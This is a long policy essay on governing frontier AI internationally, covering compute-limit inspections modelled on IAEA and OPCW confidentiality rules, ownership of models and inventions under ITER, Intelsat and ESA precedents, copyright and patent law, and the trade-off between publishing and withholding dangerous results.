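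Bostrom argues that this would be fairer than a project owned by the US government, and measures fairness with the Gini coefficient. The coefficient is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 when one person owns everything. If a fraction *p* of the world's people share everything equally and the rest get nothing, it is 1 − *p*. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population, so a project they all owned equally would have a coefficient of about 0.96. Bostrom estimates that the world's stock ownership today is slightly more equal, at about 0.90 to 0.92.

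The nine founding countries of Intelsat for AGI have about 9% of the world's people, so by the same method this coalition would score 0.91 if their citizens shared everything equally. Open investment therefore has an advantage over a purely American project but not over every coalition.

Control can also be less widely spread than profits. In Bostrom's example, shares carry 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each, depending on their class. If the founders held 1% of all shares, all in the top class, and everyone else held shares in the lowest class, the founders would have 91% of the votes. Bostrom would prefer both votes and profits to be widely spread, but the model doesn't guarantee this.

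Bostrom leaves most safety rules to the host government and treats international agreements as optional. An inspectorate could fill that gap, but a company that had to stop an expensive training run might claim that the government had broken the promise not to expropriate its property. The inspectorate's treaty should therefore say that safety orders do not count as expropriation. Governments that owned shares would lose money when inspectors stopped a run, which is a reason not to let those governments decide individual cases.

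### How nuclear and chemical inspectors handle secrets

Companies will resist inspection if they expect it to expose their methods. Nuclear and chemical companies had the same worry, and the treaties on those technologies contain detailed rules that an AI charter could borrow.

Article VII of the IAEA Statute bars all staff, even guards, from disclosing industrial secrets or other confidential information. The ban is "subject to their responsibilities to the Agency", so an inspector who finds a violation can still report it to superiors. Iran cited this article in 2021 when it complained that the agency's reports contained too much detail.

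The stronger rules of 1997 are in a Model Additional Protocol, a standard text that each country adapts into its own agreement (IAEA, *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System*, 1997). The protocol lets inspectors visit more places, usually with at least 24 hours' written notice. During an inspection of a nuclear site, they can ask to see another part of the site with two hours' notice or less.

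In return, Article 7 gives the inspected country a right to managed access, which lets it shield secrets from the inspectors. A country can request managed access to protect commercial information, to meet safety or security requirements, or to prevent the spread of knowledge useful for making weapons. However, the arrangements must not stop inspectors from doing the work needed to give "credible assurance" that the place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

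The methods are simple. *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002), a State Department analysis, lists several that the United States and the agency agreed on. Staff may remove papers from offices, cover equipment and log off computers. They may also restrict the inspectors' instruments to the purpose of the visit and, in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to part of a site.

Article 15 requires the IAEA to protect the information with a strict confidentiality system, which must include rules for handling information, conditions of employment for staff and procedures for suspected leaks. The agency's board, on which member states sit, approves the system and reviews it periodically. The IAEA also keeps dust and other samples anonymous during analysis, so that laboratory staff do not know which plant a sample came from.

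The Chemical Weapons Convention has more detailed rules, perhaps because its inspectors visit ordinary chemical companies as well as military sites. The rules are in the *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the inspections. Inspectors may request only the information they need, and may not record unrelated things they happen to see. Sensitive plans and photographs can stay locked up at the plant, and the inspection report contains only facts relevant to compliance.

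The OPCW may publish general information about its work if its member states agree, but it needs a country's express consent to publish anything else about that country. Other members routinely receive each country's declarations and general reports on inspections, and must protect any confidential material in them.

OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the five years after it, and the ban on disclosure in the Chemical Weapons Convention's confidentiality annex has no end date. If a staff member leaks a secret, the director-general investigates and can punish them, and in serious cases can waive their immunity from national courts. But the OPCW itself is not liable for leaks, so an AI charter should set up a fund to compensate companies for them.

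### Checking one training run

Suppose governments agree that no company may use more than 10^26 calculations to train a model. An inspector has to confirm that a company stayed under the limit without learning how it trained the model.

Sometimes counting the chips is enough. A chip that can do at most 10^15 calculations a second can do at most about 5.2 × 10^21 in 60 days. If the company trains on 10,000 of these chips for that long, it can do at most about 5.2 × 10^25 calculations, about half the limit. The inspector needs to know only the number of chips, their type and the dates.

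With 40,000 chips, the maximum is 2.1 × 10^26, about twice the limit. The company replies that its chips ran at 40% of their top speed because they spent much of the time waiting for data, so the real total was 8.3 × 10^25. This may well be true, but the proof is in the company's training records, which also reveal its method.

Covering the equipment and logging off the computers would not help here. Those measures work at a nuclear plant because the inspector has come to measure uranium, which is not in the computers. In a data center, the evidence and the secrets are in the same machines. The inspectorate would need a checking computer that could examine the records and report only the answer. The process might work like this:

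1. Before training starts, the company gives the inspectorate a confidential list of its chips, as Krawec suggests. Inspectors count them and attach power meters. Company staff escort the inspectors and cover anything irrelevant.
2. During training, the company regularly saves a copy of the model and gives the inspectorate a hash of each one. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Nobody can reconstruct the model from it, but if the company later changed the saved copy, the hash would no longer match.
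3. Afterwards, inspectors choose parts of the run at random. On the company's premises, a checking computer that both sides have examined repeats those parts and confirms that each leads to the next saved copy. It uses the results to work out the total number of calculations, and compares this with the power readings to look for unreported work.
4. The computer reports that the run was under the limit, over it or unresolved. It then erases the company's files.

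Each step draws on existing proposals. Baker and colleagues describe repeating parts of a run and checking the claimed amount of computing against power use. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes special hardware that could show a run met agreed requirements without revealing exactly how much computing or data it used.

A company could still cheat by training a model in several stages, each under the limit. The limit should therefore apply to the total across all stages, and the first saved copy should contain either random numbers or a model whose earlier training the inspectorate has already counted. A company could also show inspectors a small training run and sell a model from a larger one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that secure hardware could compare the hash of the model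 in use with the hash from the verified run, and estimates that this would be feasible in one to four years.

The charter would also have to settle who receives each kind of information. Borrowing from the nuclear and chemical rules, it could provide:

| Information | Who receives it | What the inspectorate may publish |
|---|---|---|
| Location, number and type of chips | Assigned inspectors and the host government | Worldwide totals |
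| Training code, data and model weights | The checking computer only | Nothing |
| Exact number of calculations and speed of the chips | The checking computer only | Nothing |
| Whether the run was under the limit, over it or unresolved | The company and all member governments | The result, after the company has had time to respond |
| Design of the checking computer | Everyone | The full design |

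This differs from the chemical rules in two ways. Other governments would get the result but would not routinely see each country's declarations, because a list of chips and sites could help a competitor or a saboteur. The inspectorate could also publish a result without the host government's consent. Otherwise, a government could stop the public from learning that one of its companies had broken the limit.

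The company should get a chance to explain an apparent violation before the inspectorate draws a conclusion, as countries do under the nuclear protocol. Within 60 days, the IAEA must also tell the country what inspectors did about a question, and it must report the results within 30 days of establishing them. An AI inspectorate would probably need shorter deadlines, since a company could release the model in the meantime.

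If the company refuses access to the evidence, the result stays unresolved. Baker and colleagues suggest that states could presume a violation when someone refuses to cooperate, as they do with nuclear technology. AI companies have already redacted outside evaluators' findings, and a company that could do so without consequence would have little reason to redact only its real secrets.

### Hidden data centers and copied models

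Software is much easier to hide than uranium. A model can fit on a few storage drives, and training one leaves no radioactive traces for inspectors to collect.

Inspectors can look for the hardware that large training runs use. Baker and colleagues consider projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Such projects need large buildings and a lot of electricity, and few companies make the chips. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, Brundage imagines an inspectorate that tracks the chip supply to find the largest data centers and then inspects them. Satellite images and national intelligence could help find undeclared sites.

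Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent ways to catch violations, so that a cheat would have to defeat all of them:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that monitor data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things such as power use
- programs for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

The methods that rely on people need little new technology and could start soonest, but they may fail if only a few loyal people know about a violation. The technical methods could give more certainty, but Baker and colleagues think cheats could probably evade them until researchers make substantial progress.

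Inspecting chips does much less to prevent copying. A thief or a customer may be able to run a trained model on far fewer chips than were needed to train it. An inspectorate could require companies to protect their weights, but it could not find every stolen copy. Better training methods would also let companies build more dangerous models without exceeding a fixed limit. Governments would have to lower the limit periodically, and would then have more sites to inspect. An inspectorate can slow the development of dangerous models and give governments warning, but it can't control everything that happens to a model after it is trained. Brundage likewise concludes that an IAEA for AI would not be enough to prevent international crises over AI.

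### Leaks

An inspector could leak a secret for money, or out of loyalty to a government. The nuclear protocol lets a country reject a proposed inspector within three months, and the chemical rules require at least 30 days' notice before an employee gets access to confidential information about a country. Both rules help exclude known spies, but a government could also use them to exclude the most capable inspectors. A charter could limit how many inspectors a country can reject.

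Former inspectors are a harder problem, because the best-paid jobs for them would be at AI companies. It would be difficult to prove that someone had passed on an idea they remembered from an inspection. A one- or two-year ban on working for competitors of the companies they had inspected would help, since methods go out of date quickly, but it would also make recruitment harder.

The most reliable way to protect a secret is for inspectors never to learn it. US nuclear rules take a step in this direction by letting the NRC, the country's nuclear regulator, withhold a document from the public without also deciding whether it may physically go to the IAEA. The checking computer goes further, because the training method never leaves the company's building and no inspector sees it.

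The risk then shifts to the equipment. A spy who tampered with a device that reads the data passing between chips could use it to steal a model. Baker and colleagues want all sides to examine such devices thoroughly, and recommend open-source designs for some of the security hardware. The inspectorate should therefore publish the little intellectual property it would own, the designs of its equipment, so that companies and governments can check them.

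Secrets are also easier to protect when inspectors check a compute limit than when they test a model's capabilities. To find out whether a model can help someone make a weapon, testers have to run it and ask it questions, and they may need to retrain it. Secure hardware could keep the weights hidden during the tests, but the testers would still learn what the model can do, and some of those results would be dangerous to publish.

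### Skill without building models

People who build AI every day know where a company could hide something, but inspectors who never build any might miss it. Talented engineers might also find inspection work dull.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has shown that inspectors can become skilled without making what they inspect. It builds no nuclear weapons, but its Statute provides for technical staff and laboratories and lets it acquire its own equipment when what is available is inadequate. According to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), the agency made nearly 3,000 field verifications in 2025, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals. It also continues to develop equipment for inspectors.

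AI changes faster than nuclear technology, so an AI inspectorate would have to work harder to keep up than a nuclear one. It could train small models for practice and pay a team to try to fool its checks, neither of which would require it to own an advanced model. It could also recruit well-known researchers, who attract others. Reddel and Pataki note that Britain's AI safety institute hired Geoffrey Irving and its American counterpart hired Paul Christiano, both prominent in AI safety. But two appointments at national institutes do not prove that an international body could recruit hundreds of engineers.

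The skills an inspectorate needs depend on the rules it enforces. It would mainly need experts in chips and computer security to enforce a compute limit, and they would not have to know the latest training methods. But to judge whether a model is dangerous, it would need people who understand the most advanced systems, who are much harder to keep outside AI companies.

### Exemptions for powerful countries

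Nuclear inspection rules are weakest for the countries that already have nuclear weapons. NTI's *IAEA Additional Protocol* (2021) notes that these countries' protocols differ significantly from the model protocol. The United States can exclude any activity with direct national security significance, and according to the *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, it alone decides which activities qualify. Britain's version, in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Protocol Additional to the Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain* (2018), omits the requirement that managed access still let inspectors give credible assurance that nothing is undeclared. It requires only that they be able to resolve questions about what Britain has reported.

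These exemptions make some sense for nuclear weapons, because the inspections mainly exist to stop countries that don't have the weapons from acquiring them. The same exemptions would defeat the purpose of an AI inspectorate, because the United States and China have many of the most capable AI companies and both could describe almost any advanced model as important to national security.

Other countries can refuse the stronger rules too. *IAEA chief says planned US-Saudi nuclear deal 'very satisfactory' on inspections* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the civil nuclear agreement the United States and Saudi Arabia planned in November 2026 does not include the Additional Protocol. The agreement has critics, but the IAEA's head was satisfied with its inspection terms. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps* adds that inspectors could arrive at two hours'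 notice, but only at declared sites. An AI inspectorate with the same limits could check every known data center but would have no right to enter a hidden one. Member states can also put pressure on the inspectors, as they did when they removed the OPCW's director-general in 2002.

Even so, powerful countries sometimes accept inspections that they could refuse. The United States had no duty under the NPT to open its civil nuclear plants to inspectors, but from 1967 it offered to do so. Countries such as Germany and Japan feared that inspections would cost their companies money and expose the companies' secrets, while American competitors avoided inspection. According to the State Department's analysis, the offer was critical to persuading these countries to join the treaty. AI companies have the same reason to object if inspectors visit them and not their foreign rivals. A charter could address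 this by making inspections reciprocal, so that neither the United States nor China had to admit inspectors until the other did.

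## Who should own inventions, data and models

An inspectorate can leave ownership with the companies it inspects, but a joint laboratory needs ownership rules before anyone will lend it a model. CERN is only a partial guide, because its treaty has no article on intellectual property and its main work never depended on a competitor's secrets. Three other international projects wrote ownership rules into their founding documents, and all three relied on companies to build expensive technology.

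ITER is building an experimental fusion reactor in southern France. Its members are China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea, the United States and Euratom, the European nuclear community. Intelsat ran communications satellites. The European Space Agency (ESA) develops satellites and launchers for European states.

### Who holds title

Under an annex to ITER's treaty, the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006), whoever generates intellectual property during the project owns it. Members contribute largely by supplying parts for the reactor, so a member, or a company working for it, owns what it invents in doing so. The ITER Organization owns what its own staff invent, including staff on loan from members. If a member and the Organization create something together and nobody can separate their contributions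 for legal protection, they own it jointly and must agree on how to use their rights.

Intelsat's 1971 Operating Agreement gave the organization much narrower rights. Under Article 17, it acquired "those rights, but no more than those rights" that it and its investors needed in common. Contractors kept title to their inventions, as partners in CERN's joint projects normally do. Intelsat's board could depart from this in exceptional cases, for example when Intelsat needed a patent that the contractor was unable or unwilling to obtain in time.

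Under Article III of ESA's 1975 Convention, the agency and its contractors settle in each contract who owns the contractors' inventions, but it must secure suitable rights to see, disclose and use them (English text in Slovenia's ratification law, Uradni list RS, *Zakon o ratifikaciji Konvencije o ustanovitvi Evropske vesoljske agencije (MKEVA)*, 2024). ESA owns the "reduced data" from experiments, which are the usable measurements that scientists extract from raw instrument readings.

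ESA's member states can change the detailed rules by a two-thirds majority. ITER's annex is part of the treaty, so every party must ratify an amendment. An AI charter would do better to copy ESA by putting the principles in the treaty and the details in rules that a supermajority can update.

### Free use and paid use

Ownership matters less if other people have a right to use the technology. ITER Organization's *Intellectual property* distinguishes three kinds of use, and the owner's duties weaken from one to the next:

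- For publicly funded fusion research, the owner must give the other members and the Organization a free license that it cannot revoke at will.
- For commercial fusion, the owner may charge. It must offer the other members a license on terms at least as good as any outsider gets, and they can pass the rights on to their own companies.
- For other uses, such as putting a new magnet in a hospital scanner, the annex only encourages the owner to make a deal.

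Background IP stays with its owner, but a company that builds a patented part into the reactor must usually license the patent free of charge for public fusion research. Trade secrets get more protection. The ITER Organization may use them for free to build, run and repair the reactor, but researchers elsewhere may have to pay for a license or buy the finished part, and the owner only has to use its "best efforts" to provide either.

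These terms would have little effect unless members put them in their contracts. The US government attached the whole text to its contract for Oak Ridge National Laboratory, as *Annex of Information and Intellectual Property*. ITER also asks contractors to declare their background IP before they start. *The framework for sharing ITER intellectual property* (Takano, 2016) describes a shared database that records these declarations and new inventions, so that members can find out what they may license.

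Intelsat divided uses more simply. Its investors, and others in member countries, could use new inventions for free with Intelsat's satellites and the ground stations connected to them. For any other purpose, they had to negotiate fair and reasonable terms with the owner. They could be charged for any older technology they needed from the contractor, even when they used it with the satellites.

ESA is more generous with the inventions it owns. Member states, and people and companies under their jurisdiction, may use them free of charge for their own purposes, which the Convention does not limit to research or space. But this right does not apply if a contract leaves title with the company.

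### What gets published, and when

ESA must publish scientific results or make them widely available "after prior use by the scientists responsible for the experiments". ITER must do the same after a reasonable period that gives owners time to protect their inventions. Neither organization's treaty sets a deadline.

Intelsat's Article 17 lets the organization disclose new inventions to its investors and to others in member countries. That group can be very large, but it is not the general public, and the article does not require Intelsat to publish anything.

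An AI laboratory could apply ESA's rule for experimental results to its models. The team that trained a model might get six months to study it before other researchers received the same access. The charter should state the period, because a team that could choose its own would have little reason to end it.

### One model under three sets of rules

Suppose a joint AI laboratory wants a model that predicts faults in power grids. A company lends it a general-purpose base model, whose weights are a trade secret. The laboratory's staff and a national laboratory in a member state train the model together on records from real grids and produce one file of improved weights.

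None of the three treaties covers this case directly. The table applies their rules by analogy, with power grids in place of fusion or satellites.

| Question | ITER's rules | Intelsat's rules | ESA's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the improved weights? | The two laboratories jointly own the improvement. The company still owns the base model inside it. | The national laboratory owns its contribution and the company owns the base model. The joint laboratory takes only the rights it needs. | The contract decides. |
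| Who may use them free? | Only the joint laboratory, to run its own facilities. | Probably nobody. The improvement is free for use with the joint laboratory's own service, but the base model is not. | Anyone in a member state, if the joint laboratory owns the weights. |
| Who may sell them? | The two laboratories, with the company's permission. They must also offer licenses to other members for commercial grid use. | The owners, if they all agree. Others must negotiate terms. | The contract decides, and transfers outside the member states need authorization. |
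| Who may publish them? | Nobody, without the company's consent. | Nobody, without the company's consent. The joint laboratory may be able to share them within member countries on agreed terms. | The joint laboratory, if the weights count as scientific results and the contract allows it. |

The result under ITER's rules is surprising, since they seem to guarantee free use for public research. A university in another member state would get the improvement free but would have to pay the company for the base model needed to run it, even though the university's government had already helped pay for the training.

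ITER's commercial rule, which requires the owner to offer members terms as good as any outsider gets, might not help much either. Many AI companies sell access to their best models but never license the weights, so there would be no outside license to compare with. The charter would need to treat paid access as a comparable deal or let an arbitrator set the price.

The three levels of use also depend on a clear boundary around the field. A fusion magnet has a few uses outside fusion, but a general-purpose model that has learned about power grids can also write contracts and software. If the charter defines the field as power grids, most of the model's commercial value comes from uses outside the field, where the owner's duties are weakest. If it defines the field as AI, nearly every use falls inside it, and the owner would be sharing its whole business.

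ESA's rules create the opposite problem. If the laboratory owned the weights, the company's competitors in member states could use them for their own purposes without paying. The company would either demand a contract that removed this right or refuse to lend its model.

Members might also use export controls to withhold the weights altogether. The ITER treaty does not require any member to transfer technology contrary to its export controls. If an AI organization's charter included the same exception, a government could put advanced weights on its export control list and stop sharing them, even if the rest of the charter gave other members a free license.

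### Old and new work in the same file

Under ITER's joint ownership rule, the creators of inseparable work are supposed to agree on how to handle it, but once the work exists, each of them can block the others. In the grid example, even if the two laboratories agreed on everything, they could not use the weights without the company's agreement. The ITER annex counts derivative works as improvements, but has no special rule for an improvement that contains someone else's trade secret.

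Sometimes the laboratory can keep the new work separate by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies the base model's calculations. Suppose one layer of the base model has a table *W* of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, or 16 million in all. The laboratory leaves *W* unchanged and trains two much thinner tables: *A*, which is 4,000 by 16, and *B*, which is 16 by 4,000. When the model runs, it uses

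*W* + *AB*

in place of *W*. Together, *A* and *B* contain 128,000 weights, or 0.8% as many as *W*. The laboratory can store them in their own file, own them and even publish them, while the company keeps *W* secret.

This makes ownership much clearer, but an adapter needs the base model it was made for, so the laboratory can't use it if the company withdraws that model. Small adapters may also be inadequate for changing the model's abilities substantially.

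Another method is to train a new model on the base model's answers. The new model contains none of the company's weights, but it may reproduce much of what made the original valuable. The company would probably want to forbid this, while the laboratory might regard it as ordinary research. The contract should specify whether such a model counts as generated IP or as a copy of the background IP.

### Secrets held by a body with immunity

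Because a trade secret loses its protection once it becomes public, a company that lends one needs to know what happens after a leak.

ITER requires recipients to keep marked information confidential, and the ITER Organization must pay for damage if it misuses a contractor's secret. This is better than the chemical weapons inspectorate's rule, which exempts the organization from liability for leaks. But collecting the money could be difficult, because ITER has the immunities it needs for its work and its council can waive them only unanimously. Disputes under the treaty go to talks and mediation, with arbitration only if both sides agree. A company is not a party to the treaty, so it would need an arbitration clause in its own contract.

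The laboratory might also be unable to pay. Suppose it has a budget of €500 million a year, and a leak costs the company €2 billion. ITER's members are not liable for its debts, so under a similar charter the company could win its case and recover only a fraction of the loss. Insurance or a guarantee from the member states would make the promise to pay more credible. Insurers and states would probably limit the amount they cover, and a company with a very valuable model might then prefer to keep the weights on its own machines.

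### Training data under copyright

Immunity creates a different problem when a secret or creative work belongs to someone who never agreed to take part. If a laboratory copies millions of books and articles to train a model, their authors may have no court in which to sue it.

The law they would rely on is also unsettled. In the United States, the main question is whether training counts as fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) reports that American courts had not settled this by 5 November 2026. In September, a federal appeals court ruled against Ross Intelligence, a startup that had used material derived from Thomson Reuters' legal summaries to develop a search tool. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls this the first American appellate ruling on whether AI training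 can be fair use. But the court stressed that it was not deciding a case about generative AI (Law360, *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*).

Two lower court rulings from June 2025 also depended on the facts of each case. In one, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge considered training on books separately from the company's storage of pirated copies, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026). A laboratory should therefore record both how it obtained and how it used each work.

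EU copyright law has an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of material. Copyright owners can opt out of it (IP Helpdesk, *CJEU Grand Chamber rules music sampling and pastiche*, 2026). A publisher's case against Google gave the EU's highest court a chance to say how the exception applies to AI. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), an advisory opinion in that case, concludes that training a language model involves copying the works it uses. However, Szpunar advised the court not to answer the questions about training, partly because nothing showed that Google had trained on the publisher's articles (CJEU, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). The judgment may therefore leave the matter open.

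The same EU directive has a separate exception for scientific research organizations, and copyright owners cannot opt out of that one. A joint laboratory might qualify, but not if a company with decisive influence over it gets preferential access to its results. The laboratory could therefore lose its legal right to the data by making a generous deal with one company.

A hospital or software company that received a copy of the model could still be sued at home, even if the laboratory itself were immune. Companies might also have the laboratory do training that would be illegal for them to do themselves. To prevent both problems, the charter should make the laboratory follow its host country's copyright law and accept arbitration with copyright owners. Similarly, ITER must obey French law on health, safety and the environment despite its immunities.

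### Inventions without a clear human inventor

The laboratory's models will also produce inventions, but patent law still requires a human inventor. USPTO's *Revised inventorship guidance for AI-assisted inventions* (2025) treats AI as a tool and applies the same test as for any other invention, which is that a human being must have conceived it. According to the guidance, as quoted in Mondaq's *USPTO Issues New Guidance on AI-Assisted Inventorship, Rescinding Its 2024 Guidance*, the person must have had an idea of the whole invention clear enough that somebody with ordinary skill could make it without extensive research.

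Suppose a researcher asks the laboratory's model for a cheaper material for power cables, and the model supplies both the material and the recipe. The researcher probably has not conceived the invention, because stating a desired result is not enough, according to 商傳媒's *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026), which summarizes advice from the law firm Nixon Peabody. The researcher would have a better claim after giving the model specific data and precise conditions, or after doing creative work on its suggestions. The US patent office's guidance does not bind the courts, which have not yet ruled on its approach.

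Sterne Kessler's *AI Is Inventing Molecules* argues that calling AI a tool makes sense when it only checks a human idea, but not when it supplies the missing structure or method. The law firm wants owners to be able to apply for patents without naming an inventor. Until the law changes, an AI-made invention could be valuable and new but impossible to patent in the United States.

In February 2026, a board of appeal at the European Patent Office decided that applicants can, in principle, name an inventor for something they developed with AI. The board, quoted in Just Patent Law's *T 0528/25* (2026), reasoned that such work needs some human input, so it should be possible to identify a person who made a "causal contribution". This test seems easier to meet than the American one, so the researcher with the cable material might get a patent in Europe but not in the United States.

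The applicant in that case, Stephen Thaler, still lost. He had named himself as the inventor but added that a machine called DABUS had conceived the invention. The board found these statements too contradictory to identify an inventor clearly, according to the EPO's *Abstract on Article 081 EPC for the decision T0528/25 of 05.02.2026*. Germany's highest civil court had accepted similar wording on a different form in 2024.

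Joint projects also risk leaving an inventor off a patent, because several employers' staff may work on the same invention. In April 2026, an American appeals court held patents invalid because they omitted an inventor whom nobody could find. Crowell & Moring's *Who Invented That?* (2026) explains that the law allows corrections, but everyone concerned must have notice and a hearing. IPWatchdog's *Correcting the Uncorrectable* (2026) warns that AI could make such omissions more common, since records may show plenty of human activity but not who conceived the invention. The laboratory should keep its researchers' instructions to the model and record who selected and changed the results.

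These patent rules also weaken the treaties' ownership clauses. A charter can give the laboratory title to everything its staff invent, but it cannot create a patent where national law recognizes no inventor. In that case, the laboratory would have to choose between secrecy and publication. Publication is the better default for a public body if the invention is harmless, because it makes it much harder for anyone else to patent the same thing later.

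### Terms that companies might accept

Intelsat's ownership rule would probably appeal most to AI companies, because they could take part without giving up ownership of their models. But its free license covered little beyond Intelsat's own system, so a charter should add something closer to ITER's right to use the technology for public research. The license also has to cover the base model, or it will fail as in the grid example.

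A charter could combine them like this:

1. The company keeps its base model and owns any improved weights that contain it.
2. Before training starts, the company gives the laboratory a free license to run both versions for public research and public services. The license continues if the company or its government leaves, as licenses do under ITER's rules.
3. Researchers in every member state can use the improved model through the laboratory's servers, so they do not need a copy of the weights.
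4. The laboratory owns the datasets, tests, methods and adapters that its staff create.
5. The company may sell the improved model, but must offer companies in member states the same prices as its other customers. An arbitrator sets the price if there is nothing to compare.
6. The company gets no rights to the inventions that researchers make with the model.

Taxpayers may object that they are paying to improve a product that a company will own. A royalty would answer part of this objection, perhaps only a small part. If the laboratory spends €200 million on training and the company earns €100 million a year from the improved model, a 10% royalty would bring in €10 million a year. Recovering the cost would take 20 years, and the model would be obsolete long before then. Most of the public's return would have to come from using the model, so the license matters more than the royalty.

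AI companies might still refuse such terms. ITER and Intelsat paid their contractors to build things that few other customers wanted, whereas a leading AI company can sell its model to millions of people. The treaties show what governments agreed on, but they are weaker evidence of what AI companies would accept. The donations to RAISE, the EU's AI-for-science scheme, are only somewhat encouraging, because letting a laboratory retrain a model is a much larger concession than giving researchers access to it.

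If the companies' terms are too restrictive, the laboratory can start from an open-weight model or train its own. It should own the resulting model, as the organization would in MacAskill's closed project, and give members a free research license like the one ITER gives for its staff's inventions. The first model might be worse than one a company could have lent, but no company could withdraw it.

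## When publishing does more harm than secrecy

A laboratory that owns a model has the right to publish it or keep it secret, but ownership doesn't determine which it should do. CERN's treaty requires publication and has no exception for dangerous results, while MacAskill's closed project would keep its weights secret unless two thirds of the votes favored release. A charter could instead require the organization to publish unless publication would add more harm than benefit, given how soon others would find or release the same thing.

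### What publishing adds

Only the harm that a release adds counts against publishing. If a laboratory's model is no better than one that anybody can already download, releasing it gives criminals almost nothing new, even if the model is dangerous. If nobody else could build a similar model for two years, releasing the model would add two years of both harm and benefit.

Suppose that publishing a result would do harm worth *H* and good worth *B* each month, until others released the same thing *T* months later. Keeping it secret costs *K*, which includes security and the errors that outsiders would have caught. Withholding is then worthwhile if

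(*H* − *B*) × *T* > *K*

Suppose publishing a result would do €5 million of harm and €3 million of good a month, and keeping it secret would cost €4 million in total. If others would take six months to find the result themselves, withholding it avoids a net loss of €12 million, well above the cost of secrecy. If they would take one month, withholding it avoids a net loss of only €2 million, which is less than secrecy costs, so the laboratory should publish.

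Nobody can measure these quantities well, but the formula shows what a committee would need to argue about. *H* has to include unlikely disasters. A 1% chance each month of a disaster costing €10 billion adds €100 million to *H*, which can outweigh a lot of ordinary benefit.

### Four kinds of output

When deciding whether to release model weights, the laboratory should mainly compare its model with the best open model. It can't count on its own safeguards because users can remove them, and some open models barely have any. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks in one evaluation. The Centre for Future Generations' three-stage release scheme only tightens access, but an old model can become safer to release as open models overtake it. The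 laboratory should therefore repeat the comparison regularly.

Training methods need a different comparison because they mainly affect who can build a model. Suppose a model that could help with serious attacks costs €500 million to train, and a new method cuts this to €50 million. Publishing the method would let many more organizations build such a model, including some that would release it without safeguards. The laboratory also has trouble estimating how soon others will find the method, since companies keep their methods secret and may already have this one. A short delay makes sense for such methods, but the laboratory can immediately publish those that only make small models more reliable.

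The case for publishing is strongest for safety findings, because a method for detecting a deceptive model is most useful if every developer has it. The main exception is a trick that defeats the safeguards of models already in use. The laboratory should tell the developers of those models first and publish once they have had time to fix the problem. If a model has open weights, its developer cannot fix the copies that people have downloaded, so waiting achieves less.

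The laboratory can usually publish the conclusion of an evaluation and withhold the dangerous material behind it. Outsiders then have to take the conclusion on trust, unless the organization lets independent experts check the evidence under a duty of secrecy like that of nuclear inspectors. Sometimes a demonstration is enough. For example, someone who claims to have broken a cipher can decrypt a message that a skeptic has encrypted, without revealing the method. This doesn't work for a weakness that only makes an attack somewhat faster, so an expert would have to read the proof.

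### How long a secret lasts

Open-weight models give a rough guide to how long secrecy lasts, because their release puts an ability beyond anyone's control. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts how many days open models took to match the scores of closed models. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best public closed models. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The scores combine many tests, so these figures measure general ability.

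The lag in cybersecurity is longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an estimate of six to seven months, dated 16 October, so the best open models were then about as good at hacking tasks as closed models from March or April. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

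Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones depend heavily on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 sets of tests and found a lag of eight to ten months on private ones, but only four to six on public ones. Models may have seen the public tests during training, so the longer figure may be closer to the truth. However, Epoch AI puts the average lag in general ability since January 2026 at four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gets a similar figure from the length of tasks that models can complete. Closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models could, and the length was doubling every 5.5 months, so open models were about 4.4 months behind.

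A particular secret can last longer than these averages, or not as long. The averages are measured from a closed model's public release, but a company may have used the model internally for months before that. A rival company may also make the same discovery long before any open model can. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had "separately found weaknesses" in widely used cryptography in recent months. If two companies can do that independently, a third probably can too.

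### What a six-month delay can do

A delay does the most good when people use it to repair whatever the secret would help attackers exploit. Suppose a flaw affects many systems, and their operators repair them at a steady pace over *R* months. If attackers learn of the flaw *T* months after repairs begin, the remaining danger, as a share of what it would have been with immediate publication, is

(1 − *T*/*R*)²

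Danger here means the number of unrepaired systems multiplied by the time attackers have to exploit them. Delaying publication reduces both, so the danger falls quickly. A six-month delay leaves 16% of the danger if repairs take ten months, and 77% if they take four years. If nobody starts repairs until the secret comes out, the delay postpones the danger without reducing it.

The cryptographic weaknesses are a hard case because repairing them is slow. The repair involves moving to post-quantum cryptography, a set of newer methods that are designed to withstand quantum computers and are unaffected by these weaknesses. A six-month delay from the companies' statement would keep the methods of attack secret until 5 June 2027.

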